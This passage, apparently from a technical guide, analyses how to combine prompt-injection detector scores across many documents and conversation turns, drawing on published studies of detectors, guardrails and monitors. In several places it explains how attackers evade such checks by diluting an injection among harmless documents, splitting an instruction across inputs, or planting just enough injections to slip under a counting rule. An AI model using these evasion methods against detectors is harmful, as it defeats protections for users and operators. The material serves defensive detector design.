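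DeFuse's AUC values are a less reliable guide to its performance in use. The detector targets one family of attacks, and the test attacks came from the same generator as its training data. On wordings kept out of training, its AUC fell to 0.977, and it caught 88.0% of injections while flagging 4.7% of benign documents. The study did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

Some detectors raise few false alarms on long documents. Heimann and colleagues flagged a contract if any of its windows scored above 0.5. Under this rule, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 1.0% of their 683 commercial contracts, while ProtectAI v2 flagged 60.6% and deepset 91.4%. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none, but it was no better than chance at telling injected contracts from clean ones.

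### Length or kind of text

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* also tested whether a threshold chosen on one collection of documents works on others. It set the threshold to flag about 5% of benign emails from the energy company Enron and applied it unchanged to four other collections. On full-length documents from GovReport, a collection of long government reports, the false-alarm rate rose to 83.9%. The study attributes this rise to the number of windows and rules out subject matter as the cause.

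Enron's result implies a per-window rate of about 0.16%, and we can check that claim by using this rate to predict the results for the other collections. The rate is much lower than the earlier 2% because the threshold is now 0.94 instead of 0.5. The last column comes from a separate test in which every document was exactly 100 words long and the threshold was again set on Enron emails.

| Collection | Typical number of windows | Flagged at full length | Predicted from Enron | Flagged at 100 words |
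|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 38 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 38 | 9.3% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| C4 (web pages) | 40 | 17.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| Wikipedia | 193 | 46.0% | 26.2% | 8.5% |
| GovReport | 1,335 | 83.9% | 87.7% | 5.5% |

GovReport fits the claim. Its reports have about 35 times as many windows as Enron's emails, and that alone predicts slightly more false alarms than DeFuse raised. C4 doesn't fit, because DeFuse flagged three times as many of its documents as Enron emails, even though its typical page has only two more windows.

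Length could still explain part of C4's excess. The window counts are for the median document in each collection, and a minority of very long web pages would raise the false-positive rate without changing the median. In the 100-word test, every document has 18 windows, so length can't explain the differences there. DeFuse still flagged Wikipedia articles more than twice as often as Enron emails, and C4 pages almost twice as often as the emails.

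Both length and kind of text matter, and length matters far more for very long documents. Making the threshold stricter for longer documents would correct for the number of windows, but the builder would still need benign examples of each kind of text the assistant handles.

### Scoring everything together

A detector that scores all 20 inputs as one string gives the request a single verdict, so false alarms don't accumulate across inputs. It can also detect connections between inputs. But an injection in one input is far more diluted in the combined string. And if the detector returns only a score, the application can't tell which input to remove and may have to stop the whole request.

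Joint scoring is not a serious option for a detector with a 512-token limit. Truncating the joined string would leave only part of the first document. Splitting it into windows would produce almost the same scores as splitting each input separately, except for the few windows that span two inputs. Joint scoring is practical only with a model that can process the whole request at once, usually a large language model prompted to act as a judge.

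The best evidence on how surrounding documents affect such models' verdicts comes from a related task. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language-model guardrails that look for harmful requests instead of injections. The guardrails judged 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages related to the query. The passages did not change whether a query was harmful, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

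On average, the guardrails' verdicts changed on 10.9% of the queries, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with 24% of its verdicts changing, about nine in ten of them from right to wrong. When the guardrails checked a model's answers instead of the queries, 8.4% of their verdicts changed. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes.

Adding more passages did not greatly increase the number of changed verdicts, but it made some guardrails' changes more harmful. The share of Llama Guard 4's changes that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. She et al. also tested harmless queries that resemble harmful ones, where most changes corrected false alarms. Harmless documents seem to push these models towards a verdict of "safe" whatever the query, which looks a lot like the dilution in smaller detectors.

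Simple remedies did little. With more reasoning, one model's verdicts on queries changed about half a percentage point less often. Instructions to ignore the retrieved documents reduced the number of changes for three of the five guardrails, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. These results are a reason for caution about joint scoring, but the size of the effect could be quite different for an injection judge, which must examine the documents instead of ignoring them.

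Some designs use context and still locate the injection. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) compares individual sentences with the user's trusted instruction and with neighbouring sentences, then removes only the stretches that don't fit the instruction. This method works at a finer scale than whole inputs but, unlike an ordinary detector run on windows, still takes into account what the user asked for.

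### A second check on the whole request

An attacker can split an instruction across inputs that each look harmless, and no rule that uses only their separate verdicts can reliably detect it. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Devil is in the Context* that detecting such attacks may require linking information across sources and keeping relevant context from earlier interactions. In practice, that means adding a second check that examines the inputs together.

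*AgentWatcher* (2026) is an example of such a check. Its monitor is a language model that receives the user's task, the untrusted text and the assistant's response, which may include planned tool calls. A response that fails to answer the task, or does something beyond it, counts as a sign of injection. The monitor must also report any injection it finds even when the response looks correct, and quote the injected instructions. The application can then search the inputs for the quoted text, which helps to find the responsible document. Because the monitor needs the response, the application has to hold back any action until the check is finished.

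The joint check should be able to flag a request that the separate checks passed. The *cascade* that Heimann and colleagues recommend for contracts cannot do this, because a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screens every document and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, reviews only the documents that Haiku flags. Their cascade removed Haiku's false alarms on clean contracts without missing more injections, and it cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything. But if an instruction is divided over several harmless-looking inputs, the first model in a cascade may flag none of them, and the stronger model would then not review them.

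Adding a joint check doesn't have to cause many more false alarms. In the running example, the worst-of rule flags 18.2% of benign requests. A joint check that flags 1% of benign requests would raise the total to at most 19.2%. If the joint check can only add flags, it can't lower the detection rate. Letting it overrule the detector's verdicts on single inputs would be riskier, because harmless documents easily pushed the guardrails in She and colleagues' study towards "safe".

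The main drawback of a joint check is the amount of text it has to process, which is 100,000 tokens for 20 documents of 5,000 tokens each. If an agent receives the documents one at a time and rechecks everything after each arrival, the total is about a million tokens, unless the system can reuse earlier computation. It takes less computation to run the joint check once, just before the agent sends a message, changes a file or does anything else that is hard to undo. Later actions would need a new check if the agent had read more untrusted text since the last one.

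A joint check can still miss an attack. An injection that fools the assistant may also fool the judge, a weakness NIST warns about in language-model detectors. The judge can also examine only what the application supplies. If part of an instruction arrived in an earlier conversation and the application did not keep that text, the judge cannot connect it with the rest.

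## Averages, counts and mixed rules

The worst-of rule uses only the highest score. Other rules also use the remaining scores, and builders like them mainly because they seem likely to produce fewer false alarms. Whether they work depends on how the evidence of an attack is distributed across the inputs. Evidence is *sparse* if it appears in one or a few inputs and the rest look normal, and *spread out* if many inputs each show a weak sign.

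Machine-learning researchers study this problem as *multiple-instance learning*, in which labels are known for "bags" of items but not for the individual items. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) sets out the standard assumption that a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive item. A request with one poisoned email fits this assumption. The injection detector in *BrowseSafe++* (2026) uses the same formulation and gives a web page the score of its highest-scoring window.

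Other problems need a different assumption. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) deals with drugs that change most of the cells in an image. One odd cell means little, so the method labels an image positive only if enough of its cells are positive, based on their mean score.

### The mean

The simplest alternative is to average the scores and compare the result with a threshold:

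mean = (s₁ + … + s_N) / N.

Averaging works well when each item gives a weak, noisy signal of the same fact, because much of the noise cancels out and the signal remains.

Averaging hides an attack when only a few inputs show signs of it. If the injected input in the running example scores 0.99 and the other nineteen score 0.02, the mean is only 0.07. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a harmless request with three slightly odd emails at 0.35 and seventeen inputs at 0.02 also averages 0.07. Any threshold that catches the attack also flags the harmless request. If the attacker can add eighty more harmless documents that also score 0.02, the mean of the poisoned request falls to 0.03.

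A weighted mean can do better. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) includes one that weights each score by itself, giving the sum of the squared scores divided by the sum of the scores. The poisoned request then gets 0.72 and the harmless one 0.27. But if the nineteen benign inputs score 0.10 instead of 0.02, the poisoned request drops to 0.40, so an attacker can still lower the result by adding documents that look faintly suspicious.

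The same comparison mentions an earlier study in which the plain mean beat the maximum, even though averaging seems to contradict the standard assumption. One possible reason is that training with the maximum corrects the model only on the highest-scoring item, so the model may fail to learn from the others. This problem doesn't affect a builder who combines the scores of an already trained detector.

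*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly averaging can fail on long texts. Its probes are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. The researchers set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or inside very long stretches of code.

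| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest mean over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two rows use the same trained linear probe. Averaging its scores missed only 13.7% of short attacks. The third row uses a more elaborate probe, so its better balance isn't due to the combining rule alone. The probes also target misuse by users rather than injection, but the arithmetic of combining scores is the same for a short harmful passage in a long text. The third row suggests a sensible mixture of averaging over neighbouring text, where one attack may trigger several scores, and taking the maximum over everything else.

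The maximum also beat the mean in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements in model answers. It did so in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, though by only 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUC on average across four question-answering benchmarks. The method pools learned token features before classifying them, so the result is only indirect evidence about pooling finished scores.

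### Counting flags

A counting rule flags the request if at least k inputs score at or above the threshold t:

number of inputs with sᵢ ≥ t is at least k.

Engineers use this rule to combine reports from sensor networks. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) explains that it covers several familiar rules. Setting k to 1 gives the worst-of rule, setting it to N requires unanimity, and setting it to N/2 gives a majority vote.

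For the running example, k = 2 looks attractive at first. A benign request now needs two false alarms, and the per-request FPR falls from 18.2% to 1.7%. But a request with one injection also needs a second flag, which can come only from a mistake on a harmless input:

0.9 × (1 − 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 0.156.

Including the rare cases in which the detector misses the injection but wrongly flags two other inputs, the detection rate is 15.8%, down from 91.7%. The table shows how quickly this rate changes if the attacker plants more injections, assuming the detector's errors on them are independent.

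| Injected inputs out of 20 | Flagged with k = 1 | Flagged with k = 2 | Flagged with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 91.7% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 84.0% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97.6% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

The attacker chooses how many injections to plant. Requiring three flags would be an excellent rule against five injections, but someone who knows or guesses that the system needs two flags will plant only one.

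A stricter threshold reduces false alarms with a much smaller loss of detections than requiring two flags. Jacob and colleagues' detector caught 94.8% of injections at a false positive rate of 1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. With 20 inputs, the two-flag rule at the 1% threshold would flag 1.7% of benign requests and 17% of those with one injection. The worst-of rule at the 0.05% threshold would flag 1.0% and 48%, respectively.

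*Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) gives the counting rule as optimal when a central unit combines the decisions of identical sensors. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) adds that the decisions must be independent given the true state and that all sensors must have the same error rates. Several similar detectors run on one text might come close to meeting both conditions. Twenty inputs with one injection don't meet the second, because the detector flags the injected input 90% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time.

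Clustered false alarms make counting even worse. In the earlier example, all the detector's mistakes fall on a company's security team, at 10% of their benign inputs. The two-flag rule would still flag 61% of the team's benign requests. Everyone else would get no false alarms, so if one of their requests contained only one injection, it would never get a second flag and the rule would miss it.

*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* also warns that several transmissions from one sensor are repeated decisions and do not count as extra sensors. Overlapping windows are similar, because one sentence can set off flags in two of them. If a builder counts flagged windows, the rule's strictness depends on whether the sentence falls in an overlap. Counting flagged inputs instead avoids this.

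### The mean of the top few scores

A compromise is to sort the scores and average only the highest m:

top-m mean = (s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₘ₎) / m,

where s₍₁₎ is the highest score. With m = 1 this is the maximum, and with m = N it is the ordinary mean. Extra harmless documents can't lower the result once a request has at least m inputs, which is a real advantage over the mean.

The average depends on how many inputs carry the signal. With m = 3 inputs and benign scores of 0.02, one injection scoring 0.99 gives an average of 0.34, two give 0.67 and three give 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore catch a request with two injections but miss a request with one. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the single injection, but it would also flag the harmless request with three emails that each score 0.35.

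The weights can be unequal. *Multi-Instance Multi-Scale CNN for Medical Image Classification* (2019) lets the model learn a weight for each rank, on the reasoning that higher values matter more. That method combines image features, but the idea is easy to apply to detector scores. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would give the poisoned request 0.80 and the harmless one 0.35, enough to separate them. They would also make the rule behave almost like the maximum, and for single injections, most of the improvement comes from this move back towards the worst-of rule.

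### Peak plus accumulation

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) combines the maximum with a bonus for repetition. It is meant for attacks that a user spreads over several turns of a conversation. A firewall between the application and the model compares each turn with lists of suspicious phrases, grouped into categories with fixed weights. For example, an attempt to switch the model into "developer mode" scores 0.5, and a claim that an administrator has given permission scores 0.3. The firewall blocks the conversation when the score reaches 0.7.

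One might average the turns and give later ones more weight. Corll proves that this can't detect persistence. If every turn has the same score s and turn i has weight wᵢ, then

Σ(s × wᵢ) / Σwᵢ = s × Σwᵢ / Σwᵢ = s.

An average does not rise just because there are more turns. Twenty turns that each score 0.5 have the same average as one, 0.5, which is below the threshold. More generally, a weighted average can never exceed the highest score in it.

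Corll's formula adds evidence instead:

score = peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × extra categories + bonuses, capped at 1.

The peak is the highest score of any turn, and the match ratio is the share of turns that contain at least one suspicious phrase. Each category after the first adds 0.15. Scores that rise over three or more turns in a row add 0.2, and repeated resending of nearly the same message by the user adds 0.7.

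In one of Corll's worked examples, all four turns match the same category and score 0.5. The peak is 0.5 and the match ratio is 1, so the total is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the firewall blocks the conversation. The weighted average would have been 0.5.

Corll tuned the settings on one part of the data and tested them on another. The formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 benign conversations (1.20%). Most of the benign conversations were real ChatGPT conversations, and the false alarms came from ordinary activities such as role-play, so the false-positive rate is fairly credible for chat.

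The detection rate is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on how Corll built the test attacks, which are probably more uniform than real ones. No public set of multi-turn injections existed, so Corll assembled 579 of the 588 attacks from phrases in a public collection and wrote the other nine by hand. When Corll raised the weight on the match ratio from 0.375 to 0.400, detection rose from 77.4% to 89.8%. Attacks whose turns all matched a category worth 0.3 had been scoring 0.675, and the change raised them all to the 0.7 needed for detection.

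The labels are a more serious problem for applying the formula to documents. Corll labelled sixty conversations benign even though each contained one injection turn among three or four harmless ones, and counted it as a success that the formula passed all sixty. This makes some sense in a chat, where one person writes every turn and a single odd phrase may be innocent. The label is wrong for an assistant that reads documents, because one bad document is enough to compromise it. If those sixty conversations counted as attacks, the detection rate would be 82.4%, and it would be lower still on a test set with more of them.

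In the running example, one document that scores 0.5 would bring the total to 0.5 + 0.45/20 = 0.52, and the request would pass. Nine of the twenty documents would have to match the same category for the total to reach 0.7. The match ratio is an average, so harmless text dilutes it. In Corll's results, 15 of the 54 missed attacks were escalating conversations whose harmless opening turns had lowered the ratio.

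The formula can work better with a classifier, because a single strong score can then pass the threshold on its own. But the builder has to change the definition of a match. Corll counts any score above zero, and a classifier scores almost every text above zero, so the match ratio would almost always be 1 and a request would gain 0.45 whether or not it contained an attack. Counting only scores above, say, 0.3 would avoid this. Even then, the total can't be lower than the peak, so the formula flags everything the worst-of rule flags at the same threshold, and sometimes more. It can find extra attacks, but it can't reduce false alarms unless the builder also raises the threshold.

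### When the maximum loses

Some evidence counts against using the maximum. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried to detect AI agents that fail silently, for instance by giving up politely without finishing the task. At each step, they measured how far the model's internal activations were from their average in successful runs. They had decided in advance to score each run by its largest distance, then compared this with the mean distance, the mean of the three largest distances and the distance at the last step.

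The maximum was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. The table gives the AUC for six of them. GSM8K contains school math problems, FinQA questions require calculations from financial reports, and the two τ-bench rows differ in which model simulates the customer.

| Dataset and agent | Maximum | Mean | Top-three mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 7B | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
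| GSM8K, Qwen 32B | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.656 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 24B | 0.631 | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| FinQA, Llama 8B | 0.726 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.758 |
| τ-bench, Llama 8B, GPT-4o customer | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.710 |
| τ-bench, Llama 8B, open-model customer | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.725 | 0.596 |

Naagarajan and Streif suggest that a wrong calculation disturbs several steps mildly, which favours averaging, whereas when an agent gives up, it often does so in one conspicuous step. The figures mostly fit this explanation. On these figures, the maximum is also the safer choice. It was never more than 0.044 behind the best rule on the ten datasets with reported figures, while the mean was 0.159 behind in the last row.

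The results provide little evidence about single injections. All the steps in a run come from one agent working on one task, so an early error can make the later steps unusual too. The emails in a request usually come from different people, and an instruction hidden in one doesn't change the wording of the others, so there is no reason to expect the other nineteen scores to rise.

The study is more relevant if the builder monitors what the agent does after reading an injection. A hijacked agent might take several slightly odd steps, in which case the top-three mean would be worth trying. The builder should choose between such rules on one set of labelled runs and test the chosen rule on another. For this reason, Naagarajan and Streif kept the maximum for their main results, although a different rule would have turned one of their losses into a tie.

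### Matching the rule to the evidence

Some injections are spread across several inputs. An attacker may divide an instruction among several documents, or alter every document in a shared folder they can access. But a rule that flags a request because many of its inputs look slightly suspicious will also flag harmless requests whose inputs share a misleading format or subject. This is a strong argument for keeping the worst-of rule as the main one, and adding a rule for spread-out injections only if tests on the application's own benign requests show that it raises few extra alarms.

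The hardest case is a few weak signals among many inputs, because they barely change the maximum score and there are too few of them to shift the mean much. Donoho and Jin, in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a statistic for this case that doesn't require knowing in advance how many signals there are or how strong they are. It needs a p-value for each item rather than a raw detector score.

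The table shows how each rule scores three requests of 20 inputs each. The harmless request has three inputs at 0.35 and the rest at 0.02. The sparse attack has one input at 0.99 and the rest at 0.02. In the spread-out attack, every input scores 0.40. A rule is useful against an attack if it scores that attack clearly above the harmless request. The peak-plus-accumulation rule here counts scores of 0.3 or more as matches and omits the category and bonus terms.

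| Rule | Harmless request | Sparse attack | Spread-out attack | Evidence it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (worst-of) | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.40 | Sparse |
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.40 | Spread out |
| Mean weighted by score | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.40 | Sparse, if benign scores are very low |
| Number of inputs at 0.3 or more | 3 | 1 | 20 | Spread out |
| Mean of the top three | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Strong signals in about three inputs |
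| Peak plus accumulation | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.85 | Both, if benign inputs rarely score 0.3 together |

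## Combining scores as probabilities or p-values

The maximum, the mean and the count can be computed without knowing what a score means. A detector score of 0.35 doesn't mean a 35% chance that the input contains an injection. If it did, probability theory would determine how to combine twenty such scores. But a builder can convert scores into quantities with a definite meaning, then derive a rule for combining them.

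### Why a score is not a probability

A score works as a probability if, among all the texts that score about 0.05, about 5% contain an injection. Released detectors' scores are far from this. In *Confidently Wrong*, the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts was 0.028 for ProtectAI v2, 0.021 for the smaller Prompt Guard 2 and 0.004 for the larger one. At these thresholds, the three detectors missed 55%, 84% and 53% of direct injections, respectively. Most of the attacks therefore scored below 0.03, which as a probability would mean they were almost certainly safe.

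High scores can be just as misleading. At the error rates Liu measured for PIGuard on AgentDojo, if one output in 1,000 contained an injection, only about one in 270 outputs scoring 0.5 or more would actually contain one.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, researchers sort texts into bins by score, take the gap between each bin's average score and its true share of injections, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of texts in its bin. A useless detector can have a low error when injections are rare. In *Confidently Wrong*, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an error of only 0.062 on 60 injected and 778 benign documents, although its scores for the injected documents were on average 0.907 below the ideal of 1. Injected documents made up only 7% of the total, so even scoring all of them zero could add only about 0.07 to the error.

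Guard models that screen for harmful content have a similar problem. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), the best model's calibration error on prompts averaged 14.4%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average of 8.75% for its own guard and finds that some of the most accurate classifiers give less reliable probabilities.

With labelled data, a builder can correct the scores, commonly by *temperature scaling*. This method converts a score s to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), divides them by a constant fitted to the data, and converts the result back to a score. Shire and Kim applied it to two detectors they had trained, and the calibration error fell from about 0.011 to 0.005. The detectors still raised as many false alarms on difficult harmless prompts, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, which division leaves unchanged, so the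 score stays at 0.5.

Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change the worst-of rule's decisions once the builder has adjusted the threshold. It does change the result of any rule that adds or multiplies scores.

The conversion also has to match the base rate. Suppose half the texts in a builder's calibration set contain injections, and 95% of the texts that score 0.95 are attacks, which is odds of 19 to 1. In the earlier example of ten injected requests in 10,000, with twenty inputs each, only one input in 20,000 contains an injection. The same score then gives odds of 19 to 19,999, or a probability of about 0.1%.

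### The chance of at least one injection

Suppose the builder has made these corrections and knows the probability pᵢ that input i contains an injection. If the inputs are independent, the calculation is the same as for accumulating false alarms, with probabilities of injection in place of false-positive rates:

P(at least one injection) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p_N) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

This rule is the *noisy-OR*. Small probabilities add up across the inputs just as small false-positive rates do.

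That makes the noisy-OR very sensitive to small errors that all the inputs share. The table shows its result when each of twenty inputs has the same probability.

| Probability for each input | Probability for the request |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 18% |
| 0.03 | 46% |
| 0.04 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 64% |
| 0.10 | 88% |

If a builder stops requests when the noisy-OR reaches 50%, a request with 20 inputs would get through if each input scored 0.03 but not if each scored 0.04. A detector whose calibration error is several percentage points can't support that distinction. If the detector gives ordinary documents 0.05 when the true probability is 0.001, the noisy-OR reports a 64% chance of an attack instead of 2%.

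The builder can check live traffic for such errors. The average of calibrated probabilities over many inputs should match the share of inputs that contain injections. If one input in 20,000 contains an injection, the average should be about 0.00005, and a request with twenty documents scored at 0.05 each should be very rare.

Injections may not be independent either. An attacker who can edit a shared folder may poison several documents at once, so an injection in one makes an injection in another more likely. Without independence, the same limits apply as for false alarms. If each of twenty inputs has a 0.05 probability of containing an injection, the chance of at least one injection can be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

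### When only the request has a label

Calibration needs labelled inputs, but a builder may have labels only for whole requests. For example, the builder may know from a log that the assistant sent an email it shouldn't have, but not which of the twenty inputs caused it. Learning from such labels is multiple-instance learning again, with each request as a bag of inputs.

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, studied this problem in drug design. A molecule can bend into many shapes, and perhaps only one of them fits the molecule's target. Chemists can measure whether the molecule binds but often don't know which shape binds. Dietterich and colleagues compared algorithms for predicting which molecules smell of musk. The algorithm that treated every shape of a musky molecule as a positive example did much worse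 than those that allowed for a single responsible shape.

The same mistake would cause large errors with injections. If a builder labels all twenty inputs of a compromised request as injected and only one of them is, 95% of those labels are wrong. A better way is to fit the conversion from scores to probabilities so that each request's noisy-OR agrees with the request's label.

Benign requests don't have this problem, because one request known to be clean supplies twenty correctly labelled benign inputs.

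### Averaging likelihood ratios

The base rate is hard to know and may change from week to week. A *likelihood ratio* keeps the evidence in a score separate from it. For an input with score sᵢ,

Lᵢ = (how often injected inputs get this score) / (how often benign inputs get this score).

A ratio of 200 means the score is 200 times as common among injected inputs as among clean ones, and a ratio of 1 means the score is not evidence either way. The odds of an injection after seeing the score are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the ratio. In the running example, a flag has a ratio of 0.9/0.01 = 90, and a pass has a ratio of 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1.

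To combine the ratios, suppose that exactly one of N inputs contains an injection, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that the scores are independent. If it is input j, the other inputs are benign and their scores are as likely as they would be in a clean request. The whole set of scores is therefore Lⱼ times as likely as in a clean request. Since j could be any input with probability 1/N, the ratio for the request is

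L = (L₁ + … + L_N) / N.

The right rule for a single injection is thus to average the likelihood ratios. Averaging the raw scores hid the attack because a score can't exceed 1, so nineteen low scores easily outweighed one high one. A likelihood ratio has no upper limit, so one very large ratio can keep the average high.

The average still depends on how many inputs the request contains. One ratio of 200 and four of 1 give an average of 204/5 = 40.8, while one ratio of 200 and 49 of 1 give 249/50, or about 5. The same top score is weaker evidence in the larger request because a benign request with more inputs has more chances to produce such a score by accident.

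Whether the larger request is also less likely to contain an attack depends on where attacks come from. If one request in 1,000 contains an injection regardless of size, these averages give probabilities of about 4% for the small request and 0.5% for the large one. But if every document has the same chance of carrying an injection, say one in 20,000, a request with 50 documents starts with ten times the risk of one with five. The two effects then almost cancel, and both probabilities are around 1%. The second assumption seems more realistic for an assistant that reads public web pages, though the first may suit a targeted attack, such as one poisoned email sent to a particular employee.

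With plain verdicts, one flag among twenty inputs gives an average ratio of (90 + 19 × 0.1)/20, or about 4.6. If one request in 1,000 contains an injection, roughly one in 220 requests with a single flag is a real attack. This is close to the worst-of rule's rate of about one attack per 200 alarms.

If some inputs are more likely than others to carry the injection, the builder can also weight each ratio by that input's share of the risk. Suppose a request contains two public web pages and 18 internal documents, and a web page is ten times as likely to contain an injection as an internal document. A ratio of 200 on one web page and 1 on every other input gives a ratio of 53 for the request, compared with 6 if the 200 is on an internal document.

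### How far a likelihood ratio can be trusted

The weak point is the top half of the fraction. It requires scores from injected inputs, and attackers decide what the next injection looks like. *Confidently Wrong* shows how much this matters. The study fixed each detector's threshold on direct prompts, then tried it on emails and tables with a "hijack" instruction at the end, such as an order to answer in emoji or in another language. Dividing the study's detection rates by its false-positive rates gives the likelihood ratio of a flag:

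| Detector | Direct injections | Hijack instructions in documents |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 45 | 0.8 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 47 | 2.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 16 | 1.2 |

A builder who had measured the first column would multiply the odds of an attack by 45 when ProtectAI v2 flagged a document. In the second column, the detector flagged documents without an injection slightly more often than documents with one. The second column may be too low, because the study truncated inputs at 512 tokens, which may have cut off some attacks placed at the end of the document.

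New calibration data can repair some detectors but not others. The study also used a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge, with its probability of answering "yes" as the score. At the threshold set on the direct prompts, the judge missed 81% of the hijack instructions, but its AUC was 0.91, so a new threshold would have caught many more of them. ProtectAI v2 had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, and no rescaling that preserves the order of its scores could fix that.

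When an attack covers several neighbouring pieces of text, an average of likelihood ratios can also do better than their maximum. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (Chan and Walther, 2011) compares the two for a signal that raises a run of values in a noisy sequence. The maximum was optimal only for the shortest signals, while the average was better for long signals and lost very little on short ones. Because the theory concerns runs of neighbouring values, it is more relevant to the windows of one long document than to twenty separate emails.

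### Turning scores into p-values

A *p-value* avoids the need for injected examples. The builder collects scores for n benign inputs and compares each new score with them:

p = (1 + number of benign scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1).

Suppose the sample has 1,999 benign scores. If 99 of them are at or above the new input's score, p is 100/2,000, or 0.05. If none are, p is 1/2,000, or 0.0005, the smallest value this sample can give.

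*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction to find outliers of any kind, but reverses the direction because its low scores mark outliers. If the new input is benign and resembles the sample, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, on average over possible samples. This holds for any detector, even a badly calibrated one, because the formula uses only the order of the scores.

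A p-value of 0.0005 means that the detector rarely scores benign text so highly, not that the input has a 0.05% chance of being benign. The score could be caused by an injection or by a type of benign document that the sample doesn't include.

### One small p-value or many moderate ones

The simplest way to combine p-values is the *Bonferroni* rule, which multiplies the smallest one by the number of inputs:

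p(request) = N × min(p₁, …, p_N), or 1 if that is smaller.

To flag at most 5% of benign requests, the builder flags a request when this value is 0.05 or less. With twenty inputs, that means flagging it when any input has a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Bonferroni is therefore the worst-of rule with a threshold that gets stricter as the number of inputs grows.

*Fisher's method* uses all the p-values. It computes

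X = −2 × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)

and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom, which is the distribution X follows when the p-values are independent and uniform. Several moderately low p-values can add up to a large X.

*Simes's method* is a compromise. It sorts the p-values, multiplies the k-th smallest by N/k and takes the lowest result. The *Cauchy combination test* averages tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π) over the inputs and converts the average back into a p-value. This gives very small p-values a lot of weight.

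Vovk and Wang (2012) give two other rules in *Combining p-values via averaging*. They show that twice the ordinary mean of the p-values and e (about 2.72) times their geometric mean are both valid p-values, whatever the dependence between the original p-values.

The table shows the results of applying all six rules to two requests with ten inputs each. In the first request, one input has a p-value of 0.0005 and the other nine have 0.5. In the second, all ten have 0.05.

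| Rule | One at 0.0005, nine at 0.5 | Ten at 0.05 | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.005 | 0.5 | Any |
| Simes | 0.005 | 0.05 | None, or some positive kinds |
| Cauchy | 0.005 | 0.05 | Many kinds, approximately |
| Fisher | 0.12 | 0.000007 | None |
| Twice the mean | 0.90 | 0.10 | Any |
| e × geometric mean | 0.68 | 0.14 | Any |

At a limit of 0.05, Bonferroni flags only the first request and Fisher flags only the second. The first request has the pattern that one injected document would produce. Fisher's p-value for the first request rises as harmless documents are added. With nineteen inputs at 0.5 instead of nine, Bonferroni gives 0.01 and Fisher gives about 0.40.

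The best method for combining p-values depends on the expected evidence. Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance*, showed that no single method is best in general. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, worked out the conditions that suit each common method. Fisher's method is the most powerful when every p-value tends to be low in a particular way, so it suits evidence spread across the inputs.

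Tippett's method also relies on the smallest p-value and is almost identical to Bonferroni when that value is small. They call it "very difficult to justify in practice" because the condition they found for it to be optimal is so odd. One p-value must be surprisingly small, and all the others must behave like benign ones that happen to be larger. In one of their simulations, where every test carried a signal, Tippett's method could hardly detect it.

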